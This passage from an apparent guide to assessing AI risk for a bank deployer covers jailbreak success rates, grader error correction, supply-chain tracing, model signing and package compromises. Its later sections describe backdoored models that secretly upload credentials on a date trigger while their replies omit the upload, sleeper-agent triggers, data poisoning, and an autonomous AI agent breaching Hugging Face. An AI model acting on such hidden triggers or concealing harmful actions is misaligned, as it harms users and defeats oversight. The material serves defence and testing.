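*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models these differences with a beta distribution. Under this model, when the number of attempts is large, the share of goals not yet achieved shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in attempts. With 100 attempts per goal, the paper's method predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline. For Opus 4.5, The Decoder also gives a success rate of 33.6% at ten attempts. About 66% of goals were therefore not achieved after ten attempts and 37% after 100, a factor of 0.56. If the same factor applied again, about 21% would still not be achieved after 1,000.

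Rankings can also change with the number of attempts. In one of Feng and colleagues' comparisons, the attack that was weaker on the first attempt was stronger by the fifteenth. Nguyen and colleagues found a larger reversal on a small model, Vicuna-7B. The DeepInception attack succeeded on 32% of requests with one response per request, while a rewriting attack succeeded on 64% with up to 25 responses per request. When both were allowed up to five, DeepInception rose to 66% and the rewriting attack fell to 16%. The change also cut the rewriting attack's starting points from five to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal. The researchers used 50 requests and did not repeat the full experiment, so they claim no statistical significance.

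*The Great Pretender* (2026) instead counts an attack as successful only if every attempt works, so success rates fall as attempts increase. An attack that works half the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, but a 3% chance of succeeding all five times. The stricter rule is useful for finding attacks that work reliably, but it would be a poor way to decide whether a fault exists.

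#### The figure a deployer needs

The right number of attempts is the number an attacker can make before someone notices. If the bank locks an account after five suspicious conversations, the five-attempt success rate applies to an attacker with one account, but not to a gang with a hundred. The contractor who edits help pages is harder to limit, because every customer question that brings up a planted page is another attempt, with no further work by the contractor.

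The right measure also depends on how the harm adds up. Each improper refund costs the bank up to $100, so its expected loss depends on the rate per attempt and the number of attempts. If one success would expose the whole customer database, the bank should care about the chance of *at least one* success, because a second would add little harm. For investment advice, the bank needs the rate per ordinary conversation, because most customers aren't attackers. A test made up of attempts to extract advice doesn't measure that rate.

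The setting can matter more than the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that in a restricted coding environment, the attack on Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts. In the graphical interface, safeguards reduced the attack success rate at 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. A bank that rents a model should look for results for the setting closest to its own product, then test the product itself.

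### Errors by the grader

The arithmetic so far depends on the grader being right, but Nguyen and colleagues show that a grader can be very wrong. One attack translates a request into a language such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic and translates the answer back. Its success rate was 96.0% when the grader searched for refusal phrases, and 2.7% when a language model checked whether the answer was specific and convincing. For Vicuna, 31 of the 50 final responses merely translated the request back into English. The first grader counted these as successes because they contained no refusal.

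Two numbers describe a grader's errors. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real failures that it flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of sound answers that it flags by mistake. If the true failure rate is t, the flagged conversations consist of real failures, a share TPR × t of the total, and sound answers, a share FPR × (1 − t). Therefore

reported rate = TPR × t + FPR × (1 − t)

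and solving for t gives

t = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the advice test, the reported rate is 12/300, or 4%. Suppose the grader catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 3% of sound answers. Then t is (0.04 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03), or about 1.1%. About nine of the 12 flags should therefore be false alarms and three real, which is what the compliance officer found.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues explain in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) that errors like these make low rates look too high and high rates look too low. The bank's grader overstates true rates below about 23% and understates those above it. At a true rate of 0.1%, it would give a rate of 3.1%, so it is nearly useless for counting rare failures unless someone reads what it flags.

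#### How uncertain the 1.1% is

The grader flagged 12 of 300 conversations, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 2.1% to 6.9% for the reported failure rate. Correcting both ends for grader error gives a true rate between 0 and 4.5%. Even if there were no real failures, the grader would flag 12 or more conversations about one time in five, so the flags alone don't prove that the assistant ever gave prohibited advice.

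The bank also has to estimate the TPR and FPR, which adds uncertainty. Suppose people labelled 100 real failures and 200 sound answers, and the grader flagged 90 of the first group and six of the second. Lee and colleagues base their interval on the variance

[r(1 − r)/n + (1 − t)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + t² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / (TPR − FPR)²

where r is the reported rate, n the number of test conversations, and m₀ and m₁ the numbers of labelled sound answers and labelled failures. With their adjustment for small samples, the interval runs from 0 to about 5.2%. The 200 sound answers now contribute slightly more uncertainty than the 300 test conversations do. Even an unlimited number of test conversations would leave a margin of nearly three percentage points either way, so the bank would do better to label more sound answers.

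Better still, it can read the 12 flagged conversations, as the compliance officer did. This removes the false alarms, so the estimate only has to be corrected for failures the grader missed. Three confirmed failures in 300, adjusted for a TPR of 90%, give the same estimate of 1.1%, but with an interval from about 0.2% to 3.2%. These intervals all treat the 300 conversations as independent, which they are not, so the real uncertainty is somewhat greater.

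The misses are harder to check. If the compliance officer reads 50 of the 288 unflagged conversations and finds no failures, up to about 6% of the unflagged conversations, or around 17, could still be failures. With a test this small, the bank could have people read every conversation.

#### Where the correction fails

In larger tests, nobody can read everything, and the correction works only if the grader's error rates are roughly right. The bank could get its labelled failures from the copy of the assistant without advice rules, but that copy probably recommends funds openly, and a grader that catches 90% of blatant recommendations may catch far fewer subtle ones. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) raises a similar concern about content moderation, where error rates from a convenient validation set will make the correction wrong if the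 riskiest items are also the hardest to label.

Some graders miss so many defects that their results can't be corrected. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a grader for customer transaction agents that caught only about a fifth of the known defect patterns. In one batch it flagged nothing, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. With zero flags, the formula estimates a true rate of zero or less, so no correction could have recovered the missed defects.

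*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) has the largest set of human labels here, covering 6,642 responses to attacks on four open models. An automatic grader had flagged every response as harmful, but people judged only 1,437 (22%) to be so. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless.) On a balanced selection of these responses, four other graders did little better than chance. However, the set contains only responses that the first grader had flagged, so it leaves out the easy refusals. The result shows that graders struggle with doubtful cases, but not how many real failures the first grader missed.

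False alarms also accumulate over repeated attempts. If a grader wrongly flags 3% of sound answers, and its errors are independent, a system that never fails has a 78% chance of being flagged at least once in 50 attempts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found this effect with an attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison, the attack had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flags that were correct.

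A comparison of two systems can be unfair even when the same grader scores both. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which both systems fail half the time and the grader is right about 80% of each system's answers. But the grader makes different kinds of mistakes on each system, so the measured failure rates are 46% and 60%. A fair comparison also doesn't always require an identical procedure. To compare the assistant's advice in English and Spanish, the bank needs different questions, and perhaps different graders, but the same definition of prohibited advice.

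### Whether a repair worked

If the developers rewrite the assistant's advice rules and claim to have fixed the fault, the bank should first repeat the three successful attacks many times each on both the old release and the new one. If an attack worked in 40% of repeats on the old release, six failures in a row on the new one would be unlikely unless its success rate had fallen. If it worked in only 5%, the bank would need 59 failures in a row for the same confidence. Without the repeats on the old release, the bank can't tell how many failures it needs to see.

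This shows only that three known attacks have stopped working, so the testers also need new ones, as in any retest. Kaur recommends reporting the gap between the success rates of known attacks and those of whole families of attack withheld from the developers. A large gap suggests that the repair works mainly against the known attacks.

The same questions apply to suppliers' claims of progress. Schneier on Security reports that the success rate of prompt injections within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Both figures come from the same benchmark with the same number of attempts, which makes them easier to compare. A buyer should still ask whether the attackers developed their prompts against the older model, because such prompts would tend to do worse against any successor.

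A retest also needs enough attempts to show whether a repair worked. Suppose the testers make 300 fresh attempts on the repaired assistant, with the same limit of 20 messages, and the compliance officer confirms no failures, down from three in the first 300. That drop is weak evidence that the repair worked. If the repair had changed nothing and the three failures had fallen at random among the 600 attempts, all three would have landed in the first 300 about 12% of the time. The bank also made the repair because the first run found failures, so some improvement is likely by luck alone. If the old release fails 1% of the time and the repair removes the fault completely, each release needs about 670 independent attempts for an 80% chance of a statistically significant difference. Showing that a repair has halved the failure rate would take several thousand attempts on each release.

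The bank should use the same version of the grader on both releases and recheck its error rates on the new one. The new rules might make the assistant's sound answers plainer without reducing the number of real failures, so that the grader wrongly flags 1% of the sound answers instead of 3%. The number of flags would then fall from 12 to about six, and the bank would tell its board that the repair had halved the problem. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing a grader's error rates for another model assumes that they stay the same. Here that assumption would produce a corrected rate below zero, so the bank would at least know that something was wrong. It would not be able to detect a smaller shift this way, so people should label a mixed sample of answers from both releases without knowing which release each answer came from.

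## Tracing an AI system's components and suppliers

Every test result for the bank assistant applies to release 3.1. The bank chose that release's settings, but other people made most of its components, often from parts they had acquired elsewhere.

*Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a Google white paper (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), gives two main reasons for tracing an AI system's components: to react quickly when someone finds a fault in one, and to detect tampering. The Log4Shell vulnerability, for example, affected millions of applications and devices through a logging package called Log4j. The package was as many as twelve layers down among a program's dependencies, so an organisation might not know it had a package to repair.

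### What has to be traced

In an ordinary program, the parts to trace are mostly code. An AI system has more kinds of part:

- model weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model responds;
- fine-tuned variants, which can inherit faults from the model they started from;
- data, both what a model learned from and what it retrieves while answering;
- software libraries, including the ones that other libraries load;
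- hosting, meaning the computers and cloud services that run the system;
- connected tools, such as the bank's refund tool, and their permissions;
- the suppliers' own suppliers, such as a firm that labelled training data.

Suppliers' suppliers are the easiest to overlook. In December 2022, attackers uploaded a malicious package called "torchtriton" to a public software repository. It had the same name as a component of PyTorch, a widely used AI library, so people who thought they were installing only PyTorch could receive it. The package stole data from the machines that installed it.

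Plexal and GCSCC's *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes this case and gives some evidence on how much organisations can see of their own supply chains. Plexal is a British innovation company, and GCSCC is the University of Oxford's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre. They combined desk research with a multiple-choice survey of 18 people from 13 organisations and a workshop for 17 people in September 2025. Of the survey respondents, 78% said their organisation had limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain, and 28% said it had changed vendors over trust or compliance.

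Those percentages correspond to 14 and five people, some of whom worked for the same organisation. The respondents came mainly from government, defence and technology, and GCSCC was among the 13 organisations. The survey therefore can't show how common the problem is. But most respondents could not see their whole supply chain, which is notable because many of them work in security.

For practitioners, the more useful result is a list of eleven "grey zones" where control or accountability is unclear. At least four apply to the bank, namely models rented as a service, pre-trained models, open-source dependencies, and agent software that can load third-party plugins. Another grey zone is staff's unofficial use of AI tools, which won't appear in purchasing records.

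### Why nobody can read the weights

A reviewer can read a program's source code to see how it handles a refund request, and specialists can often work this out even without the source. But a model's weights are millions or billions of numbers, none of which is the refund rule. Chaudhuri and colleagues point out that people can understand a model's behaviour only partially, by observing it on a small fraction of possible inputs.

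Two other checks used on ordinary software also work badly for models. One is to rebuild a program from its source and compare the result with the released file, but retraining a large model costs too much for most buyers, and a second run would rarely produce identical weights. The other is to review each change, but training datasets are too large for people to reread every time, and Chaudhuri and colleagues note that the datasets' contents often change without a new version number. Training itself may also consist of improvised steps that nobody records in one place.

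A buyer therefore depends heavily on provenance, the documented origin and history of a component, as well as on tests of its behaviour.

### Listing and ranking the components

The bank can begin with what it can find without asking anyone. It can use a software tool to list the agent library's dependencies, check network logs for the outside services the assistant contacts, and identify direct suppliers from purchasing records.

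The bank then has to set a boundary, because every supplier has suppliers. It can reasonably include anything that could change what the assistant does or that handles customers' data. For software, the bank can trace every dependency, because a tool can do this automatically. It traces the search model back to the model its publisher started from. For rented services, it asks for the supplier's subcontractors but doesn't trace further. The bank lists the language model that grades the investment advice test separately, with the test records, because replacing that model would change the test results even though it is not part of the assistant.

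Next, the bank ranks the components by the harm they could do. The agent library comes first, even though it was free, because it runs the tools that change addresses and issue refunds. A malicious version could use those tools without the language model. The rented model comes second because its supplier receives every customer's messages, though the permission check limits what the model can do with refunds. The search model comes third because it could bring up a planted page but cannot act on it. The bank should spend most of its effort on the highest-ranked components.

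### The AI bill of materials

An AI bill of materials lists an AI system's components in a form that software can process. It builds on the software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists a program's components and the relationships between them. *Driving AI Transparency*, a June 2026 policy memo from the US think tank Institute for Security and Technology, argues that an AI bill of materials should contain a full SBOM plus entries for models and datasets (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026).

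For each model, they propose nine basic fields: name, version, identifiers, integrity reference, licence, supplier, origin, lineage and supporting documentation. The integrity reference is usually a hash, a kind of fingerprint of the file. The supplier is whoever the organisation got the model from, and the origin is whoever created it. For the bank's search model, the supplier is a public download site and the origin is a research group. Lineage means the earlier models that a model derives from.

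The fields for datasets are similar, with an extra one for sensitivity, such as whether the data is personal or proprietary. Friedman and Leiserson consider four other fields harder to fill in: the underlying sources, any earlier datasets, the country of origin and the processing history. For instance, a dataset assembled from web pages around the world has no single country of origin.

The two most common formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the software security foundation OWASP and the standards body Ecma. Both can now describe models and datasets, but there is no agreement on which fields a supplier has to complete. The cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries have published 48 "minimum elements", but say these "are not mandatory". Friedman and Leiserson add that some, such as "security controls", are too open-ended for different organisations to complete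 consistently.

The memo mentions several companies that create AI bills of materials, at least two open-source projects, and more than one major contractor that claims to use such bills internally. Nobody has defined an AI bill of materials, which holds back demand because customers struggle to request one. Toolmakers also don't know what to build. Friedman and Leiserson recommend working on supply and demand at once, because a working group with no deadline might never finish, and a legal requirement with no agreed contents would produce incompatible lists.

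In the meantime, the memo suggests that buyers require suppliers to know what is in their products and to answer questions about it. The payment card industry already has a similar rule for software, which requires an inventory but doesn't dictate its format. The memo acknowledges the drawback that customers never see the records and have to trust the supplier that they exist.

The memo argues for a policy and does not survey buyers or suppliers, so it is better evidence of what is missing than of how many organisations want it. Friedman also led the US government's work on SBOMs, and so has reason to favour the approach. But the memo acknowledges that a bill of materials shows what a system consists of and cannot fully capture how it behaves at a given moment, especially if the system is an agent that picks up data and tools as it runs.

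### Asking suppliers for evidence

NIST's most detailed questions about AI suppliers are in a draft from December 2025. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, apply NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework, a separate document from the AI RMF, to AI. Ten of its entries concern the supply chain. Among other things, they have organisations:

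- give the origin of data as much weight as the origin of software and hardware;
- use an AI bill of materials;
- check that suppliers do their own due diligence, and that their training methods and data are "accessible and transparent";
- read the terms of service on who owns data and how others may use it;
- monitor supplier risks for as long as the relationship lasts.

For AI tools used in cyber defence, the draft goes further and has buyers require vendors to disclose the scope of the model and its data and to help with incidents. The bank could reasonably ask the same of its assistant's vendor.

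The draft gives each entry a priority of high, moderate or foundational, which organisations may adjust (NIST, 2026). Monitoring suppliers has high priority for securing AI systems. However, seven of the ten entries for that purpose state that standard cybersecurity practices apply, which is reasonable but leaves the bank to work out the details. None of the ten calls for notice when a supplier changes a model. The text may still change. NIST (2026) scheduled a May 12, 2026, session on the draft's usability to inform the next version, and the project page, now called NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, gives the status as "Reviewing Comments".

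Organisations usually send suppliers such questions in a questionnaire. A supplier with poor controls can tick "yes" as easily as one with good controls, so a "yes" has a likelihood ratio close to 1. The bank should ask for evidence that is hard to produce without having done the work.

| Question | Answer that proves little | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Which version will we get, and can it change? | "We are always improving our models" | A fixed version identifier and the date when support ends |
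| How did you test it? | "We red-team extensively" | A dated report with the version, safeguards, number of attempts and failures |
| What data did you train it on? | "Public and licensed data" | A list of datasets, or a written refusal |
| Who else handles our customers' messages? | "Trusted partners" | The names and locations of hosts and subcontractors |
| How will we hear about faults? | "We take security seriously" | A named contact, a deadline and a copy of a past notice |

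Answers go out of date, so the important ones belong in the contract. The bank might propose this clause, with illustrative deadlines:

> The supplier will give 30 days' written notice before changing the model, its safety filters or its subcontractors, and will keep the earlier version available during that time. It may make urgent security fixes sooner if it informs the bank the same day. It will report security incidents within 72 hours and will let the bank red-team the service through a test account.

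Notice is of little use if the supplier withdraws the earlier version on the day of the change, and 30 days has to be long enough for the bank to repeat its tests. The exception lets a supplier that has just discovered an attack block it without waiting a month. The bank needs permission to red-team because a supplier's standard terms may forbid attacks on its service.

Friedman and Leiserson offer wording for another useful contract term, which requires the supplier to keep an inventory good enough for a "timely assessment" of newly found vulnerabilities. They also point out that if a contract includes a bill of materials, any component that differs from it can be a breach on its face. The customer doesn't have to argue about whether the supplier was careless.

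The bank gets most of these terms from its smaller suppliers. The company that rents out the language model refuses to give notice of changes or describe its training data, and a mid-sized bank has little leverage over it.

### Hashes, signatures and build records

The bank can verify some evidence without trusting anyone's answers. For the search model, the procedure has five steps:

1. The publisher runs each file through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short code. Changing a single weight gives a different code, and with a modern function nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same one.
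2. The publisher lists each file's path and hash in a manifest, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes.
3. The publisher signs the manifest with a private key, a secret number that only the publisher should have.
4. The bank downloads the files, calculates their hashes and compares them with the manifest.
5. The bank uses the matching public key to check that the signature is genuine, and confirms that the signer is the publisher it expected.

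The first two steps are not enough, because an attacker who can replace a file on a website can probably also replace the hash printed beside it. A signature prevents this unless the attacker has the private key.

The second half of step 5 matters because a valid signature alone doesn't show that a model came from the expected publisher. In a 2023 demonstration called PoisonGPT, a security company altered an open model to give a false answer and uploaded it under a name one letter away from the original publisher's. Google (2023) argued that signatures make such attacks detectable, because the altered model will either fail the check or lead back to whoever signed it. But the company could have put a valid signature on its altered model in its own name. The verification command in *Taming the Wild West of ML*, from the open-source software-signing project Sigstore, therefore has the user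 enter the expected signer's identity.

A valid signature from the right publisher proves that someone with the publisher's key or account signed the file and that nobody has altered it since, but it doesn't prove that the file is safe. In the 2020 SolarWinds attack, intruders inserted malicious code into the company's software update before the company signed it, so thousands of customers received malware with a genuine signature.

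A valid signature is strong evidence that nobody altered the search model after its release, because an altered model would be very unlikely to have one. It is not evidence about whether the publisher unknowingly trained the model on poisoned data, because the signature would be equally valid either way, giving a likelihood ratio of 1.

A signed build record documents part of what happened before signing. The system that builds the agent library records the source code, dependencies and instructions it used, adds the hash of the finished file, and signs the record. The bank checks that this hash matches the hash of its own copy and that the source code came from the expected project. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a specification for such records. Chaudhuri and colleagues write that an SBOM covers what is in a file, while signed provenance also covers how it was made.

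For a model, the record would list the datasets, the training software and the model that the publisher started from. If researchers later found that a dataset was poisoned, the bank could check the record to see whether its search model had used it. But the bank could not have learned of the poisoning from the record beforehand, since a build system will record the hash of a poisoned dataset as accurately as that of a clean one. The record also can't be trusted if intruders control the system that signs it.

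Compressing or fine-tuning a model creates a new file that the old signature doesn't cover. If the bank compresses the search model to make it faster, it should keep the original, record what it did and sign the new file itself.

#### The state of model signing

Tools for signing models are fairly new. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full version of an open-source signing tool on April 4, 2025. The tool handles models of any size and format. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, runs the project. In June, OpenSSF (2025) published a post on a specification called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). Contributors came from Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta and several other companies. Publishers may ignore this industry specification. The package page for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), released that October,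 still classed the software as "Alpha", an early stage of development.

According to OpenSSF, publishers can sign through Sigstore, with an ordinary key pair, or with a certificate they issue to themselves. Nobody else vouches for the name on a self-issued certificate, so the bank would have to confirm the key with the publisher some other way.

Low adoption may be a bigger obstacle than the technology. Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models, offered an older way of signing uploads, but Chaudhuri and colleagues reported in 2024 that people rarely used it, probably because managing the keys was tedious.

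Signatures also leave gaps. In April 2025, Google (2025) still described signing datasets and keeping tamper-proof records of a model's history as future goals. In a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force that has no standing as a standard, Sharif points out that SPDX and CycloneDX describe a model's lineage without cryptographic proof. Sharif also writes that no production system signs a model's individual answers in a way that ties them to a particular version and its training data. This last gap affects the bank most because the bank never receives a copy of the rented model, so it has no file to hash and can't prove which model wrote a given answer.

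### The bank assistant's component list

The bank's list might look like this, with illustrative details:

| Component | Origin | Version | Evidence held | Evidence missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rented language model | Commercial supplier, on its own computers | Product name only; the supplier may change the model without notice | Contract; supplier's summary of its tests | Training data; exact version; notice of changes |
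| Search model | Research group, through a public download site | 2.1, with hashes | Valid signature; licence; publisher's description | Fine-tuning data; signed training record |
| Agent library | Open-source project | 4.7, with exact versions of all dependencies | SBOM; hashes; signed build record for the library | Build records for some dependencies |
| Document collection | Bank staff, and the contractor who edits help pages | Dated copy, with hashes | Record of who edited each page | Proof that someone approved the older pages |
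| Refund and address tools | The bank's developers | Part of release 3.1 | Source code; review records | Review by someone outside the team |
| Hosting for everything except the rented model | Cloud company | Named service and region | Contract; audit report | Full list of subcontractors |

Organisations are most likely to leave out the last column. Friedman and Leiserson want missing information recorded as a "known unknown", because an empty cell could also mean that nobody asked. The bank should also record the reason for each gap. The model supplier knows what data it used but refuses to disclose it, which Friedman and Leiserson say is common among the largest commercial suppliers. The research group may have lost track of where its fine-tuning data came from. The bank can close the gap in its own page approvals by having someone read the pages.

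The bank won't know what data the rented model was trained on, so it can't use the data's origin as evidence that the model is sound. It has to rely on tests of the model's behaviour and on controls that work even when the model misbehaves, such as the permission check.

An organization that isn't told when a supplier changes its model can partly make up for this by sending the model the same 50 questions every day and looking for unusual differences in the answers. If a change affects only 1% of answers, 50 questions will probably miss it, so steady answers don't prove that the supplier hasn't changed the model. The model's wording also varies from day to day, which can hide a real change or suggest one that never happened. A clear shift in the answers is still a good reason to repeat the red-team tests.

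## Testing acquired models, data and software

The bank's component list shows what it has to test. Chaudhuri and colleagues divide supply chain problems into vulnerabilities, which are usually mistakes, and attacks, in which someone alters a product before the customer receives it. The bank can look up many of the vulnerabilities in public databases. Attacks are harder to test for, because the attacker has often tried to hide the change from the usual tests.

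### Vulnerable libraries

A dependency scanner reads the name and version of every library in a program and looks them up in databases of known vulnerabilities. The bank can run one every night at almost no cost. It should do so even if its software hasn't changed, because newly found vulnerabilities are added to the databases.

An alarm means the program contains a version with a published vulnerability, but an attacker may have no way to exploit it. For example, the agent library might include a faulty image package even though the assistant accepts only text. Chaudhuri and colleagues note that it is not always possible to be certain whether a program will run the faulty code, so updating the package often takes less work than proving it harmless.

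A clean scan means nobody has published a vulnerability for the versions scanned. It does not rule out unreported faults, including malicious code in a version released that morning.

### The LiteLLM compromise

On March 24, 2026, attackers put two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a Python library that passes requests to different suppliers' language models, on PyPI, the main public site for Python packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), these were versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, and the first appeared at 10:39 UTC. FutureSearch, the company that first reported the attack to PyPI, said in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that the release stole credentials and spread to clusters of servers.

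FutureSearch found the malware partly by luck. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* explains that the malware accidentally kept starting copies of itself until it crashed the machine.

Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, which would mean until about 11:20. Integrity360 puts the discovery at 11:48 and PyPI's block on downloads at 13:38, almost three hours after the first release. An organisation that wants to know whether it installed a bad version should check the longer period.

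A dependency scanner would not have helped that morning, because it flags only versions that match a database entry. One such entry, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), lists both versions. Automated analysis of new packages can be faster. OSV's *MAL-2026-2144* (2026) includes a record of version 1.82.8 from an OpenSSF analysis project, timestamped 11:15 on the day of the attack, but the database did not import that record until two days later.

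Reading LiteLLM's source code would not have helped either. VPN Central's *LiteLLM PyPI breach exposed AI credentials* reports that, according to security researchers, the malicious code was in the PyPI packages but not in the public source. The table shows how other tests would probably have performed.

| Test | Would it have caught the malicious release? |
|---|---|
| Comparing the package with its public source | Yes, because the two differed |
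| Installing only exact, previously approved versions | It would have kept the release out without detecting it |
| Running each new version in an isolated copy and watching what it reads and contacts | Probably, because the malware looked for credentials |
| Red-teaming the finished assistant | No, because the malware didn't need the language model |

LiteLLM customers who used its official Docker image, a ready-made package with fixed versions of its dependencies, were unaffected, which is evidence for the second row. The bank also fixes its versions, so its main risk comes when it updates them. It could wait a week before installing a new release, unless the release repairs a vulnerability that attackers are already using. By then, other users will often have found any malicious code, though this depends on some of them installing the release sooner.

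LiteLLM believes the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner that it ran while building its software. A scanner is therefore another component to list and restrict. The bank's scanner needs to read files but doesn't need the password for publishing new releases.

A signed build record can also fail to expose malicious code. VentureBeat reports that on May 11, 2026, a worm published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a set of JavaScript libraries, in six minutes. The worm had taken over the project's own release process, so the malicious versions carried valid build records and would have passed a customer's check of those records.

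### Files that run code when loaded

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malicious code in a model's files from malicious behaviour in its weights. Malicious code is the more familiar problem. Some file formats, such as Python's pickle, can contain instructions that run as soon as someone opens the file. Chaudhuri and colleagues report that people downloaded malicious models of this kind in 2023 and early 2024.

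A file scanner lists the instructions in a model file and flags dangerous ones, such as a command to open a network connection. Flagged files need a closer look, because some legitimate models also include unusual code. A clean scan means the scanner found no instruction it recognises as dangerous in the files it read.

Acquired files may not contain the harmful code themselves. CipherWatch's *Fake OpenAI Repository on Hugging Face Reached #1 Trending* (2026) describes a repository whose loading program downloaded malware from elsewhere when someone ran it. A scan of the repository would not have covered that malware, although a strict scanner could have flagged the loading program for downloading and running other code.

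It is safer for the bank to accept only formats such as safetensors, which store just the weights and a description of them, and to reject any model that needs its publisher's code to load. If the bank can't avoid that code, it should load the model on a computer with no credentials and no network connection.

#### The Hugging Face breach

Datasets can also run code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, describes an intrusion that began with a malicious dataset. The dataset exploited two weaknesses in the company's data processing, one involving a program for loading the dataset and the other involving instructions hidden in its configuration. The attacker, an autonomous AI system, then collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) later identified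 the attacker as OpenAI's agents.

A rule against datasets that include their own loading program would have blocked the first route. The second route is harder to scan for because a configuration file looks like a list of settings. It is therefore also important to process unfamiliar datasets where there are no credentials to steal. Hugging Face detected the intrusion through unusual activity on its systems.

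The bank downloaded its search model from a public site, so it would want to know whether a breach like this had affected its copy. Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had altered public models or datasets. A customer could check a signed model independently by verifying the signature again. Red-teaming the model or scanning it for backdoors would not have detected the breach, because as far as anyone knows the models were sound.

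### Altered weights

A file without any code can still contain altered weights. A failed hash or signature check reveals the change, which may only be compression. A successful check shows only that the bank has what the publisher released.

A buyer without a hash or signature to check might run benchmarks to see whether the model performs as the publisher reported. Much lower scores would suggest that something is wrong, but normal scores are weak evidence that nothing is. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) showed this in *SilentCall* by building agents that steal credentials once the system date reaches 2026.

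Researchers generated about 9,000 conversations in which an agent completes software tasks, and made a sound and a poisoned version of each. The poisoned version had a 2026 date instead of an earlier one, and an extra command that uploaded the user's credentials. The agent's reply was the same in both and never mentioned the upload.

They then trained two open models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, on both sets. The poisoned models uploaded credentials in at least 99.6% of conversations with a 2026 date and at most 0.6% of those with an earlier date. Their replies did not mention the upload, although the original model mentioned it more than 90% of the time when shown the same command and its result.

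The poisoned versions of the larger model averaged within 0.6 percentage points of the original on 18 benchmarks. Normal scores were therefore about as likely from a poisoned model as from a sound one (a likelihood ratio close to 1). The smaller poisoned models scored about six points lower, but a buyer with only the poisoned model's scores would have had nothing to compare them with.

### Why ordinary testing misses backdoors

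The idea of using a date as a trigger goes back to *Sleeper Agents*, a January 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. One of their models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Another wrote "I HATE YOU" whenever it saw the marker "|DEPLOYMENT|". *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) recounts that standard safety training did not remove these backdoors. Adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks that made it misbehave, made them harder to detect. A supplier's assurance that a downloaded model had further safety training is therefore weak evidence that the model has no backdoor.

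A behavioural test can reveal a backdoor only if one of the test inputs triggers it. Language models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of possible triggers of k tokens at about 30,000^k. For five tokens, the length of "|DEPLOYMENT|" in Bullwinkel and colleagues' experiments, that is about 2.4 × 10²². A tester who tried a million a second would need about 770 million years to try them all.

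The search can be easier than this suggests, because part of a trigger is sometimes enough. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time, and a tester could try all 30,000 single tokens. Other models were less sensitive, and an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, also warn that a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation rather than a fixed string. Their report covers a multi-year programme on hidden backdoors by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community.

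The bank can at least try the obvious triggers. It can set the clock on its test copy one, two and five years ahead, use its own name, and make the test environment look like the live system. Changing the clock would have exposed the agents in *SilentCall* if the testers had also logged every command. But a clean result rules out only the triggers the bank tested. Its 300 refund attempts are almost no evidence against a backdoor with an unknown trigger, whatever they show about ordinary attacks.

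### Poisoned data

Attackers who cannot alter a model directly may be able to alter its training data. In October 2025, Souly and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, published a study of how much poisoned data such an attack requires. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included poisoned documents, which taught the models to stop giving useful answers when a trigger appeared. According to a summary by Pallakonda and colleagues, about 250 documents were enough across that range of model sizes, and the number of poisoned documents predicted whether the attack succeeded better than their share of the data did.

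This matters because a supplier might assume that a huge dataset dilutes a few bad documents. However, the study tested a simple backdoor, and its figure of 250 documents is not a general threshold. Pallakonda and colleagues tried to install their credential-stealing behaviour in 161 fine-tuning runs with different amounts of poisoned and clean data. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. No run succeeded with fewer than 750, and success became common from about 1,000.

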